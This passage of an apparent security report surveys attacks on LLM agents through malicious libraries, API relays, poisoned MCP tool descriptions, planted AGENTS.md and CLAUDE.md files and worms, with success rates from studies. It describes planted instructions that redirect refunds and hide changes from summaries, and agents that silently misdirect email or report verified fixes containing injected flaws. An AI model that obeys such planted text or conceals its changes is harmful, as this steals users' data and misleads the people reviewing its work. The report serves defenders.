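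The attack works only if the model follows the template's instruction, and models differ in how often they do. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks for testing prompt injection, the attack succeeded in 69% of cases with GPT-OSS-20B, 61% with Mistral-8B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. Fogel and colleagues attribute Qwen's low rate not to refusal but to its long reasoning, in which it often concentrated on the user's task or ran out of tokens. An attacker who changes the response instead does not depend on the model's compliance. The agent benchmarks used only small models, so these rates are a poor guide to larger ones.

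Defences designed for untrusted documents did little to stop the attack. Marking off outside data with delimiters had no measurable effect on AgentDojo, because the planted instruction was in the system message, not the data. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench (ASB), delimiters only reduced the attack's success rate with Mistral-8B from 83% to 79%. Telling the model to ignore injected instructions lowered it to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

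Hugging Face's automatic scans did not flag an altered file that the team uploaded, because they look for malware and unsafe data formats, not extra conditions in a template. Anyone who downloads an open model can extract the template and compare it line by line with the original developer's version. This check takes little effort and reveals any addition, but it also flags legitimate customisations, which are common. A scanner that looks for the typical pattern of a backdoor avoids some of these false alarms, but an attacker can disguise the pattern.

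### Tampering by commercial relays

Relays offer the best evidence of tampering outside the laboratory. A relay can read and write the same messages as a malicious library, and researchers can test one by sending it requests. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 428 relays, which they call routers. They bought access to 28 through online shops and found 400 free ones in public communities. One paid relay and eight free ones injected malicious code. Seventeen relays used Amazon cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one used a planted key to steal cryptocurrency.

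*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026), a blog post based on the full paper, explains the study's design. The researchers registered an account with each router and used it to connect a sandboxed coding agent. The agent worked on realistic tasks that required shell commands and package installations, and the researchers executed every tool call the router returned. They counted a router as injecting code only if it rewrote a tool call to use an attacker-controlled command or package. They also checked the Amazon accounts matching the planted credentials for later activity.

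Two of the free routers hid their behaviour. One waited until it had handled 50 requests. The other altered only sessions on Rust or Go projects in which commands ran without the user being asked for approval. Both would have passed a short test, and the sample may include other routers whose triggers the team never set off. A library could apply the same conditions, and could also use the application's files and settings to help it tell a test environment from a live one.

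Nine of 428 routers is about 2%, but this doesn't estimate the risk of relays in general, because most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and the study excluded business and invitation-only services. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) chose 20 relays that had English-language sites and accepted ordinary card or PayPal payments. They confirmed no injection in 3,332 responses to a fixed set of harmless coding and setup requests. This is reassuring about those relays under those conditions, but the team sent single requests and did not execute the commands, so the test would not have triggered a router that injects only during long agent sessions.

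Wu and colleagues found four relays that returned tool calls after the request had disabled them, but none did so in a second round of tests. Five relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for identical requests. The team could not tell whether these relays had added hidden text to the prompt or reported false counts. An unexplained rise in input tokens would give the shop a reason to examine the complete request.

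An honest relay can also expose its customers. Liu and colleagues set up deliberately weak relays, and other people's services began sending traffic through them. The researchers could see 99 credentials across 440 sessions of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was already running commands without asking for approval. Crosley points out that a customer chooses only the first relay and can't see where it forwards the request. The shop should therefore list the relay in its inventory as possibly several companies.

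### Experiments with altered responses

Liu's survey measured how often relays tamper with responses, but not how much damage this does. Luo and colleagues tested the damage by running their own relay between five models and the agents that used them. The relay waited for a genuine response, changed one field that the agent would execute, and used the customer's key to have the same model rewrite the surrounding text to match. In longer tasks, it could pass along genuine responses until the agent revealed something useful, such as a file's location, before intervening.

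One experiment used real bugs in the Python web framework Django, taken from the coding benchmark SWE-bench. The relay inserted a security flaw into the model's repair while trying to keep the program working. Twelve of the 18 bugs allowed such a change, and the team tested these with all five models. The altered repairs failed a hidden security test in 69.0% of cases, compared with 10.5% without an attack. They passed the public tests, which checked whether the repair worked, in 51.7% of cases. These are separate measures, so 69.0% is not the proportion of repairs that passed the public tests but were insecure.

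A separate test on programming exercises from the APPS benchmark measured that combination more directly. Of the altered solutions that passed the public tests, 99.7% contained the planted weakness. In a demonstration on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the relay changed one line of a Django repair so that a web page would display untrusted text without making it safe. With all five models, the agent applied the change, all the unit tests passed, and the agent reported a verified fix.

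The team then tested agents outside programming. On ASB, which covers ten roles such as finance and healthcare, altered responses misdirected the agent in 89.1% of tasks. Direct prompt injection succeeded in 42.6%, and instructions hidden in tool results in 28.1%. Luo and colleagues warn that this comparison is not like for like, because prompt injection must overcome the model's training to resist it, while a response altered after the model has answered bypasses that training. The gap reflects how little the training protects a response once the model has produced it.

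Rewriting the request can sometimes work better than changing the response. On ASB, the relay succeeded in 98.9% of tasks when it rewrote the request, more than when it changed responses. Ordinary prompt injection has to compete with the user's request, but a relay can rewrite that request, which may explain much of the difference. On the Django bugs, however, rewriting the request succeeded in only 55.6% of cases, and on APPS it never produced the weakness. Changing the response worked in at least 69% of cases in all three tests.

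Altering responses did not always succeed either. On ASB, the success rate was 99.4% for MiniMax-M2.5 but 61.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. An agent sends each tool's result back to the model, which may then detect that it never requested the action or refuse to continue. A library could edit that result as well, but it would then have to keep its changes consistent for the rest of the conversation.

Tools that inspect content caught few of the altered commands. At a 5% false-alarm limit, the best detector, which looks for text that a language model rates as unlikely, flagged 30% of the altered APPS solutions and 9% of the Django ones. A classifier trained to spot prompt injection flagged 2% and 9%, which is unsurprising because the altered code contains no instruction to a model. The extra call to rewrite the surrounding text is a better clue because it roughly doubles token use for that turn,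 but an attacker can skip it and accept a less polished response.

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, tested four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. Their router altered the model's responses in four ways. The crudest method replaced the entire response with a malicious tool call, and another added a malicious call after the genuine ones. A third also rewrote the explanation to match. The subtlest regenerated the response word by word, mixing the model's normal predictions with predictions from a prompt that contained the attack. Across 400 hand-written malicious actions, the agents' defence success rate without added protection was 0% for every method. Since even the crude replacement worked, an attacker gains little from subtlety unless a person or another program reviews the response. Lists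 of permitted commands and review by a second model helped, but neither stopped the attack completely.

### How far the relay results apply to a library

Luo and colleagues exclude malicious agent software from their threat model, and Fu and colleagues exclude attacks on the agent's local runtime. Neither team tested a library, so applying their figures to one is an inference, though a fairly safe one for the basic mechanism. There is no obvious reason why an agent that accepts an altered tool call from the network would reject the same call from a wrapper in its own process, which acts after the message has passed every check on the connection.

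The percentages transfer less well because they depend on the tasks, models and changes that each team chose, and a library might do better or worse. A library has more access than a relay because it can also interfere with whatever protects the agent. Liu and colleagues tested a gate that blocks commands involving unapproved websites or packages. According to Crosley, it stopped every injected command in a synthetic test, with 1% false alarms, but failed every time against an attacker who designed commands to evade it. A library in the same process could instead replace the gate's function or alter the command after approval. It could also get around signed responses by changing the call after the application verifies the signature.

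A malicious library is easier to inspect than a malicious relay because every machine that installs the library receives a copy of its code. A relay's operator can change the relay's behaviour privately at any time. Reviewers can read the library's code, but it won't contain the harmful part if the package fetches that part later.

The confirmed cases in Liu's survey involve relays altering responses, not libraries altering prompts. The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026 comes closer, because many applications use the LiteLLM package to reach models. Fu and colleagues describe the malicious versions as harvesting credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. Crosley reports that Liu's paper treats the incident as large-scale response injection because the attacker could have rewritten every tool call passing through. That argument rests on what the attacker could have done, without an observed change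 to a message, and Luo and colleagues separate the incident from response tampering for that reason. The incident is evidence that attackers can get code into this position and that they used it to steal. Stolen keys are useful even to an attacker who knows nothing about the application, while faking a convincing refund requires learning how the shop works.

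## A malicious plugin or tool that reaches the model through text

The shop's ticket plugin runs in its own container, so its author can't read the payment key or wrap the client library's functions. He can still add text to the model's input in every conversation, and the model can request refunds through the application.

### Early studies of third-party plugins

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to third-party plugins in March 2023. Each plugin ran on its developer's server and exchanged text with ChatGPT. The developer wrote one description of the plugin for users and another for the model, and the two could differ.

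Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, in *LLM Platform Security*, examined the 268 plugins in OpenAI's store on 6 June 2023 and a few later ones. They grouped possible attacks by whether they occur between a plugin and a user, a plugin and the platform, or two plugins. They then looked for plugins capable of each attack and found six that could take over a ChatGPT session, 12 that could capture requests meant for another plugin, and 35 that could harvest users' data. These are counts of plugins with risky capabilities, not proven attacks, and bugs or careless design may explain many of them.

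One of the six, AMZPRO, helped people write product descriptions for Amazon. Its description for the model included an instruction to reply in English. Once a user had enabled AMZPRO, ChatGPT answered in English for the rest of the session, even if the user wrote in another language and never used the plugin. This instruction was harmless, but a harmful one could have entered the conversation the same way. OpenAI told the researchers that their findings did not pose a security risk to the platform.

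A plugin can also mislead a model without giving it any instructions. *Attacks on Third-Party APIs of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Khazanchi et al., 2024) tested this by altering the data that GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini received from a weather service, a wiki and a news service, and measuring how often each change affected the model's answer. Replacing true details with false ones succeeded in about 90% or more of cases with weather data. With the wiki, it succeeded in 74% of cases on GPT-3.5-turbo and 64% on Gemini, and with news in 84% and 70%. Adding false names to news stories succeeded in only 12% and 8% of cases. Changes that contradicted what the models had learned in training sometimes had no effect.

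Both models are obsolete, but a newer model still can't verify a fact that only the plugin supplies. If the ticket plugin falsely reports that a customer has returned her parcel, the assistant may refund her. A filter that looks for injected instructions won't catch the false report, because it contains none. The shop has to check the report against its own record of returns.

### Where a plugin's text enters the prompt

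When an application connects to an MCP server, the server returns the name, description and argument schema of each of its tools. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, read the code of 11 frameworks, including LangChain and LlamaIndex, and found that all 11 pass the descriptions to the model without checking them. The plugin's author can add more text each time the application calls one of the tools.

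| Channel | When it matters | What the ticket plugin's author could write |
|---|---|---|
| Name and description | When the model plans its work and chooses a tool | A false rule about how refunds work |
| Argument schema | When the model fills in a call | A request for more customer data than the tool needs |
| Result | After a call succeeds | A ticket containing an invented claim |
| Error message | After a call fails | A claim that the lookup needs the customer's address |

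An agent's model usually reads error messages to decide what to try next. Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, confirmed that an MCP server can use them to deliver text to the model, but did not measure whether models follow it.

A schema can also collect data that a customer or another tool supplied for a different purpose. In 2023, a ChatGPT plugin called PDF Exporter requested the whole conversation so that it could produce a PDF. In a test by Iqbal and his colleagues, the conversation contained a username and password for a server, and ChatGPT sent them to the plugin. The ticket plugin's developer could give a similarly plausible reason for adding an argument called "context", and the model might fill it with order details from the shop's own database. The helpdesk token would not have given the plugin access to those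 details.

### How a description redirects an honest tool

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced the term "tool poisoning" for malicious instructions in a tool's description. The company, which sells security products for agents, tested the attack on the coding agent Cursor. It first gave Cursor a tool for adding two numbers. Following instructions in the tool's description, Cursor read the user's configuration file and private SSH key and passed them to the tool in a spare argument.

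In the second test, Cursor was also connected to a legitimate server with a tool for sending email. The adding tool's description now contained a false technical rule that all emails had to go to the attacker's address. When the user asked Cursor to email someone else, it used the legitimate tool but sent the message to that address instead. Cursor did not mention the change, which was visible only in the arguments of the tool call.

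The same attack on the shop would take five steps:

1. The assistant starts up and asks the ticket plugin for its tools. The plugin returns a normal description of its ticket reader, with an added rule that refunds for customers with expired cards must go through a certain clearing account.
2. The orchestration library places this description in the prompt, along with the description of the shop's own refund tool.
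3. A customer whose card has expired asks for £90 back and gives her new account number.
4. The model writes a refund call with the correct order and amount, but enters the clearing account.
5. The application runs the call with the payment key.

The plugin doesn't need access to the refund tool, and the shop's log shows an ordinary refund made by a tool the shop wrote. The £100 limit still applies because the payment service enforces it.

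Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, tested more than 1,300 attacks using tools from 45 real MCP servers. They found that an effective poisoned tool description states when the model should act, what it should do and why this is supposedly necessary. When they put attack texts designed for tool results into descriptions, the attacks succeeded in 0.1% of cases on Qwen3-8b with reasoning switched on, compared with 41.8% for texts written as descriptions. Wang and colleagues think the transferred texts failed because they didn't specify when to act. A low success rate in a test of poisoned results is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist poisoned descriptions.

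Attacks that changed an argument in a call the user wanted succeeded in 46.7% of cases on average. Attacks that made the agent call an unrelated tool succeeded in 36.7% of cases when the user's request matched the poisoned tool's function, and in 26.7% when it did not. Wang and colleagues suggest that a changed argument is harder to notice because the call still matches the request. The attack on the shop's refunds also changes an argument in a call the user wanted.

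### How a result carries instructions

Text in a tool's result reaches the model later than text in its description, but a malicious plugin can use the arguments of each call to adapt the result to what is happening in the conversation. The model may treat an instruction in the result as the next step of its task.

In 2023, Iqbal and his colleagues asked AutoInfra1, a ChatGPT plugin for managing servers, to list some files. The plugin returned text that told ChatGPT to say setup was incomplete and to give the user a command that would add the plugin's key to the user's server. Running the command would give the plugin's developer access to the server. The plugin needed this access to do its advertised job, so this may have been an honest but risky design. A malicious plugin that can only return text could use the same method to get code running on a user's server, if the user runs the command.

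Like a malicious library, the plugin's code can attack selectively, returning genuine tickets during the shop's tests and malicious text only when a customer has an expired card.

### How often recent models obey poisoned tools

On the MCPTox benchmark, attacks succeeded in 36.5% of cases on average across 20 model configurations, and in 72.8% of cases against OpenAI's o1-mini. Every model explicitly refused in fewer than 3% of cases. More capable models were often more vulnerable. For example, turning on reasoning in Qwen3-8b raised the attacks' success rate from 14.0% to 41.8%.

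Shaikh and Montaruli's results from July 2026 are more mixed. They ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models through the 11 frameworks and, for comparison, through OpenAI's API alone. Each agent could use a legitimate server with tools for handling files and sending web requests, and a malicious server with poisoned tools. The user made a harmless request, and a folder the agent could read contained a planted secret. A run counted as a successful attack if the agent made a call that carried out part of the attack, such as reading the secret file, or if the attacker's server received a request.

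The overall success rate was 22.9%, but it varied greatly between models.

| Model | Success rate of attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Not all of these successes were thefts. The planted secret reached the attacker's server in 255 runs, about 3% of the runs that produced a result. The test's design kept this number low, because in 1,067 runs the agent called one of the malicious server's own tools, which recorded the call but sent nothing further. A real attacker could have kept whatever the call contained.

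The choice of framework mattered much less than the choice of model. Nine of the 12 set-ups had attack success rates between 23% and 26%. Pydantic AI's rate was 16.6% because it does not allow two tools with the same name, which blocked scenarios that imitated an existing tool. AG2's rate was 4.6% because its way of running tools rarely completed the outgoing call. Neither framework inspected the tool descriptions.

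Shaikh and Montaruli reported their findings to four vendors in five disclosures, and the vendors rejected all five. Developers who want descriptions checked will therefore probably have to arrange it themselves. A simple pattern-matching scanner flagged 20 of the 45 attack scenarios, along with 7.2% of a set of harmless descriptions. It is an easy first check, but it would miss more than half of these attacks.

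### Whether stronger models solve the problem

Anthropic's newer models resisted far better than its older ones, so training can greatly reduce the risk. But newer or larger models are not always safer. Mistral Large 3 did much worse than Mistral Large 2 and a small Mistral model. A model can also identify a prompt injection and then make the harmful call anyway, as Claude Sonnet 5 did in four of its ten failed runs.

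Even a very low rate can matter because a poisoned description is present in every conversation. If an attack has an independent chance *p* of succeeding in each of *n* conversations, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With *p* = 0.4% and *n* = 500, this is about 87%. The calculation is only a rough guide because the 0.4% is an average over many scenarios, and the attack might work quite often with some descriptions and never with others.

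An attacker can also keep revising a description until it works, whereas Shaikh and Montaruli's scenarios were fixed. *MCP-ITP* (2026) automated the writing of poisoned descriptions and tested them on 12 models, including GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemini models. Shaikh and Montaruli cite a success rate of 84.2% for this method. The models and tasks differ, so this figure doesn't show how Claude Fable 5 would respond, but it is a good reason not to treat 0.4% as an upper limit.

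Better judgement also helps little if nothing in the description looks suspicious. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compared how often agents called a malicious tool when using older models (GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and newer ones (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). For attacks that relied on the wording of a description, average success rates either stayed the same or fell, from 74% to 59% in one test and from 35% to 17% in another. Two attacks that only required the malicious tool to be present succeeded in 94% and 100% of cases on the newer models.

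A model can need little persuasion to call a plugin. ChatGPT called Lexi Shopper, a 2023 plugin whose description mentioned Amazon, for a user who wanted shoes from Amazon, even though the user had asked it not to use a third-party service. A model that reliably refuses strange instructions may still choose a malicious owner's tool if the tool's description is ordinary.

### What an approval screen shows

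Many applications ask the user to approve a plugin when she connects it, and some ask again before each call. The first approval screen usually shows the plugin's name and perhaps a description. Rashidi points out that MCP does not require the text on the screen to match the text the model receives. A careful user can therefore approve a description she has never fully seen.

The plugin's author can also change the description after approval, which Invariant Labs calls a rug pull. Suppose the shop tests the ticket plugin for a week and approves it. A month later, the assistant restarts and requests the list of tools again. The server returns the same tools with the false rule about refunds added. The changed description enters the prompt even though nobody at the shop has installed or approved anything new. An MCP server can notify the application that its tools have changed, but the notice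 only triggers a refresh of the list and doesn't require the user's consent.

Invariant Labs recommends storing a hash of each approved tool description. A hash is a short code that changes if the text changes, so the application can stop when the hash no longer matches. None of the frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli examined compares one list of tools with the next, so the shop would have to add this check itself or use an outside tool. Ten days after the original disclosure, Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) announced a scanner for both poisoned and changed descriptions. A hash can't protect a tool's results, because they are supposed to differ from call to call.

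Asking the user to approve each call gives them better information, provided the screen shows all the arguments. In Invariant's tests, Cursor's confirmation screen showed a simplified summary that hid the stolen SSH key, even when expanded. In the email attack, the agent was using the legitimate tool, so the tool's name would have reassured the user.

Even a complete list of arguments helps only if the person approving the call knows what the values should be. An employee who sees "refund £90 to account 4471" can't tell from that alone whether the account number is right. If the screen also shows the number the customer entered, taken directly from the shop's records, she can compare the two. The assistant's summary can't safely replace that record, because the model wrote the summary after reading the plugin's text.

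The shop would also have to decide which calls need approval. Asking about every ticket lookup would waste much of the time the assistant saves, and staff would soon stop reading the approval screens. Asking only about payments and changes to customer accounts makes more sense, but lookups would then run without review, so a plugin could still collect data through the arguments it receives.

### When a plugin also runs code

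Someone who writes a malicious, locally installed MCP server, or a malicious skill with scripts, is both a content attacker and a code attacker, and can use whichever method is easier.

Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Agents of Chaos* when reviewing 98 sources on attacks against agents. If a package contains one attack that depends on the model following instructions and another that depends on running code, they count two attacks. The shop needs to do the same in its threat model.

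The postmark-mcp incident of September 2025 involved only code. This npm package was an MCP server that let agents send email, and its code added a hidden recipient to outgoing messages so that the attacker received copies. The attack would have worked even if the model followed no malicious instruction and wrote a correct call. A user who checked the recipient and the message before approving the call would have seen nothing wrong, because the server added the extra address afterwards. Checking the server's outgoing traffic or reviewing its code could have revealed the copying, but scanning its tool descriptions could not.

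Skills also combine text and code. In *Taming OpenClaw*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied OpenClaw, an agent that users control through messaging apps and extend with skills from the public. They built a malicious skill that replaced a legitimate one. When a user made a harmless request, the agent returned output that the attacker had chosen.

Malicious skills have also appeared in public registries. In early 2026, investigators of the ClawHavoc campaign counted 341 of them on ClawHub, OpenClaw's registry. Deng and colleagues cite a separate audit that found security vulnerabilities in about 26% of community-contributed skills. Those vulnerabilities may be honest mistakes, so the 26% is not a measure of how many skills are malicious.

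A remote MCP server can also become a code attacker if the software that connects to it has a flaw. Rashidi describes a vulnerability in mcp-remote, a program that links local applications to remote servers. A malicious server could send a specially prepared address during login and make mcp-remote run commands on the user's machine, without involving the model. Even if the ticket plugin runs on its author's servers, the shop should therefore isolate the program that connects to the plugin and keep the payment key out of that program's reach.

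## Packages that leave instructions for coding agents

The shop's developers maintain the support assistant with a coding agent, which reads the project, edits its files, runs the tests and proposes changes. They also use a test library that is never installed on the shop's server. It runs for a few seconds at a time on a developer's machine, which holds no payment key to steal. But if the library leaves a file of instructions in the project, the coding agent may read it an hour later and write the attacker's change into the assistant's code.

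A package that leaves instructions for a coding agent runs only briefly, while someone installs it, builds the program or runs the tests. Afterwards it acts through the agent, which may have different permissions. NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary*, an account of attacks on developer tools, describes agents that act with the same permissions as the signed-in user. On an ordinary laptop, an installed package has those permissions too, so the agent gives it little extra access. The agent gives it much more access if the developers confine the package to a container but let the agent propose changes on GitHub using a token the container never holds.

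The instructions can also outlast the package, because uninstalling it removes its own files but not a file it wrote elsewhere in the project. If a developer commits that file to the project's shared repository, everyone who downloads the project gets a copy, including people who never installed the package.

### Files that persuade and files that execute

An attacker can leave instructions for a coding agent in many places. Some are text that works only if a model follows it, while others are commands that the agent program, the editor or the package manager runs automatically.

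| Carrier | What happens | Must a model comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction file, such as AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md or a Cursor rule | The agent adds the text to its prompt as project guidance | Yes |
| Documentation | The agent reads it while setting up or learning about the project | Yes |
| Code comment | The agent reads it while editing or summarising code | Yes |
| Error message | The agent reads it after a command fails and decides what to try next | Yes |
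| Hook in an agent's settings file | The agent program runs a shell command when a session starts | No |
| Editor task | VS Code runs a command when someone opens the folder | No |
| Altered test script | The command runs whenever a person, an agent or a build server starts the tests | No |

In instruction-file injection, the attacker puts text in a file that the agent treats as guidance from the project's developers, so the agent initially gives it more authority than it would give text from a web page or a ticket.

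A better-trained model may ignore a malicious instruction file, but training can't stop a hook, because its command runs without any decision by the model. Fogel (2026), in *Your agents answer to Hades*, points out that Claude Code's normal approval process can't block a hook that runs at the start of a session. The hook's output also goes into the model's context, so an attacker can use one hook to run a command and then supply instructions. Claude Code marks this text as coming from a hook, and the model may report suspicious instructions instead of following them. Fogel therefore considers the command the reliable part of the attack.

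Sources differ on how much warning the user gets. Sonar's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents* states that session-start hooks run with no prompt or visible output. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* states that most tools ask once whether the user trusts the folder. These accounts are compatible, because the question covers the whole folder rather than each command. A developer who has already trusted a project will probably not be asked again when a hook is added later. Fogel adds that developers tend to accept the prompt without thinking when the project is a colleague's, and that build servers routinely disable it.

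### NVIDIA's demonstration on Codex

NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, a post from April 2026, shows an attack of this kind from start to finish. The company's red team wrote a small Go program that printed "Hello, World!". The program passed the greeting through a library the team had also written, which returned the text unchanged. A developer then asked OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to change the greeting to "Hello OpenAI".

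Codex started the task in a new, isolated environment with the agent's internet access switched off. The attack went as follows:

1. The build step ran the library's code. The library checked for an environment variable called CODEX_PROXY_CERT, which is present in Codex's environment but not on an ordinary developer's machine. Without that variable, it did nothing unusual.
2. The library found the variable and wrote a file called AGENTS.md in the project folder.
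3. Codex read the file as project guidance. The file contained an order to add a five-minute delay to the start of every Go program, to ignore any other change the user had asked for, and to keep the delay out of all summaries and messages.
4. Codex added the delay. As the file also required, it put a comment beside the delay asking any AI summariser not to mention it.
5. Codex opened a pull request, a proposed change for colleagues to review. The summary did not mention the delay.

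Switching off internet access did not stop the attack, because the library passed its instructions to the agent through a file on the same disk, and the result left the environment in the pull request that the agent was supposed to produce.

The comment was a second prompt injection, aimed at the model that wrote the summary. That model did not need to read AGENTS.md, because the first injection had put the instruction into the code it was summarising.

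NVIDIA describes one successful attack but doesn't report how often Codex obeyed the instructions. The team reported the attack in July 2025, and a current model might respond differently. The instructions were also crude, because a reviewer who compared the code with the request would have seen that the program still printed "Hello, World!" and that a five-minute pause had replaced the requested change. A more sensible attack would let the agent do what the user asked and add one small flaw.

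### OpenAI's reply

NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. On 24 July, OpenAI asked how much risk it added to an ordinary compromised dependency, and whether a reviewer would see the change in the diff, the line-by-line list of the agent's edits. NVIDIA replied on 28 July that attackers could use AI to adapt their changes and that manual review has limits. On 19 August, OpenAI concluded that the attack added no significant risk beyond that of a compromised dependency, and said it planned no changes.

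NVIDIA calls this "a fair assessment", because the attacker must already be able to run code. But it argues that agents add a new dimension to supply-chain attacks, because a malicious dependency can now redirect the tool that writes the software.

In terms of *R* and *M*, OpenAI was right about the delay. The library was part of the finished program, so it could have paused for five minutes whenever the program called it, without involving Codex. Using Codex let the library change the project's own code under a misleading summary, and that change would remain after the developers removed the library. NVIDIA also suggests the same method could run code in the automated checks that GitHub starts for a pull request, which may have access to other credentials.

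OpenAI's argument is weaker for the shop's test library, because that library isn't part of the finished assistant. If it runs in a container without a GitHub token, it also can't change the shared code directly. But it could use a coding agent to change the shared code, and through it the finished assistant, if a reviewer accepts the pull request.

### The Nx compromise

The first well-documented attack of this kind started the coding agent itself instead of leaving a file for it to find. It used malicious versions of Nx, a build tool for JavaScript projects that had 4.6 million downloads a week at the time (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025, *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*). An attacker stole a token for publishing Nx packages and released the malicious versions at about 10:32 p.m. UTC on 26 August 2025. They stayed available for just over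 five hours (Kurmi, 2025).

The malware collected tokens and environment variables with ordinary code and published them in new repositories under the victims' GitHub accounts. It also looked for the command-line versions of the AI tools Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it ran the tool with approval prompts switched off and written instructions to search the computer for wallets, keys and configuration files and list their locations in a file called inventory.txt. The malware would use this list to decide what else to upload.

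These instructions worked in a minority of cases. GitGuardian (2025) examined 366 systems on which the malware had targeted an AI tool, and the tool had written the list on only 95 of them (26%). Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* found that the AI search led to stolen data in under a quarter of cases. GitGuardian found an AI tool on 33% of the compromised systems and Wiz found one on roughly half, a difference probably due to their different samples.

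GitGuardian attributes many of the failures to tools that refused the request. Wiz also found refusals, with Claude rejecting almost a quarter of requests, but it identified several other causes. Almost a quarter of the attempts with Gemini failed because the tool could not leave its working directory. Other tools lacked credit or valid credentials, and in many cases the search covered only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

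The attacker changed the request during the attack. In *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack*, McCarty found four versions and ran them on a Mac. The first version named cryptocurrency wallets. Gemini carried it out every time, listing 37,810 files in one run, while Claude always refused. The second claimed to be part of an authorised penetration test, and Claude then listed 181,071 files. Claude followed the third in only two of ten attempts, and Gemini never completed it. Wiz, however, links the words "penetration testing" to more refusals among real victims. McCarty tested one computer, so his results don't contradict the broader data, but they show that the same wording can fail with one tool and succeed with another.

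Even when the AI search succeeded, it gave the attacker little. Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets in the roughly 20,000 files the search exposed, compared with more than 2,000 verified secrets leaked in the whole attack. The malware already had the user's access to the disk, so it could have searched for the same files itself. Wiz suggests that using an AI tool made the malware more flexible and possibly harder to detect, but less dependable.

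### TrapDoor

The TrapDoor campaign, which began on 22 May 2026, left instructions for coding agents. The Hacker News (2026), citing an analysis by the security firm Socket, reports more than 34 malicious packages in over 384 versions across the JavaScript, Python and Rust registries. Several had names that would appeal to developers of language model applications, including token-usage-tracker and prompt-engineering-toolkit.

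Several of the JavaScript packages ran a shared program that stole credentials, tested whether they worked and tried to reach other machines. The program also wrote CLAUDE.md and .cursorrules, the instruction files for Claude Code and Cursor. These files contained hidden instructions for the agent to run a "security scan" that would find the developer's secrets and send them to the attacker. If the developer removed the package, the hidden instructions would still be in the files for the agent's next session.

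The attacker also tried to plant such files without a malicious package, by opening pull requests to the public AI projects LangChain, Langflow and browser-use. Anyone can propose a change to a public project, so even a content attacker can use this method. If a maintainer had accepted one of the pull requests, the file would have reached every developer who downloaded that project's source code. Socket thought the attacker was probably testing whether such files could get through normal review.

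The Hacker News reports no case of an agent following TrapDoor's instructions or of a project accepting one of the pull requests. The credential theft, which used ordinary code, is the better-established danger. Still, the attempt shows that attackers have begun to use instruction files outside demonstrations like NVIDIA's.

### The Miasma worm

Miasma is a worm, a program that spreads copies of itself. It steals GitHub tokens and uses them to change every project the victim can edit. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* examined a wave from 3 June 2026, in which the worm pushed the same commit to five projects within 49 seconds. The commit's title described a dependency update, but the commit changed no dependencies.

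Instead, it added or altered six files. One contained the malware, and the other five were meant to start it. Hooks for Claude Code and Gemini CLI ran it at the start of a session, a VS Code task ran it when someone opened the folder, and a changed test script ran it with the project's tests. Only the fifth, an instruction file for Cursor, depended on a model following instructions. It presented running the malware as a required step in setting up the project.

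SafeDep found the hooks in 123 repositories, including one of Microsoft's. The true number may be higher, because GitHub's search doesn't cover every branch or large file. The figure also doesn't measure how many developers' machines the worm infected by this route. SafeDep could not confirm how the attacker first got access, and Fogel analysed the code of a later version, Hades, without running it. Neither SafeDep nor Fogel reports a case of Cursor's model obeying the instruction. The hooks and the VS Code task use documented features, so they almost certainly work once a developer trusts the folder.

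The worm's settings can remain after the developer deletes both the package and the project. Tenable reports that Miasma and its relative Mini Shai-Hulud search the developer's home directory for the settings files of AI tools and add a hook to each. If one of those files applies to all projects, the hook will run even in a clean project. OpenSourceMalware found that Mini Shai-Hulud writes its VS Code task to as many as fifty branches of each repository, so cleaning the main branch may leave dozens of copies.

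Hades also installs a background program that deletes the user's home directory if GitHub starts rejecting the stolen token. Revoking the token, the usual first response, therefore triggers the deletion. Fogel advises disconnecting the machine, removing that program and only then revoking the token.

### An error message that leads to a command

Coding agents, like human developers, will often run a command because an error message recommends it. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) of 0DIN, Mozilla's network for investigating security flaws in AI systems, exploited this behaviour in Claude Code. They published their demonstration, *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, on 25 June 2026.

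They built a project with ordinary setup instructions and a Python package that stopped with an error until someone initialised it. The error message included the command to do so. When a developer asked Claude Code to get the project working, the agent installed the requirements, tried the program, read the error and ran the command. This started a script that looked up a record in DNS, the internet's directory of addresses, and executed the text it found there. That text opened a connection that let the attacker control the developer's machine. The developer saw only two messages, one about initialising and one about the environment being ready.

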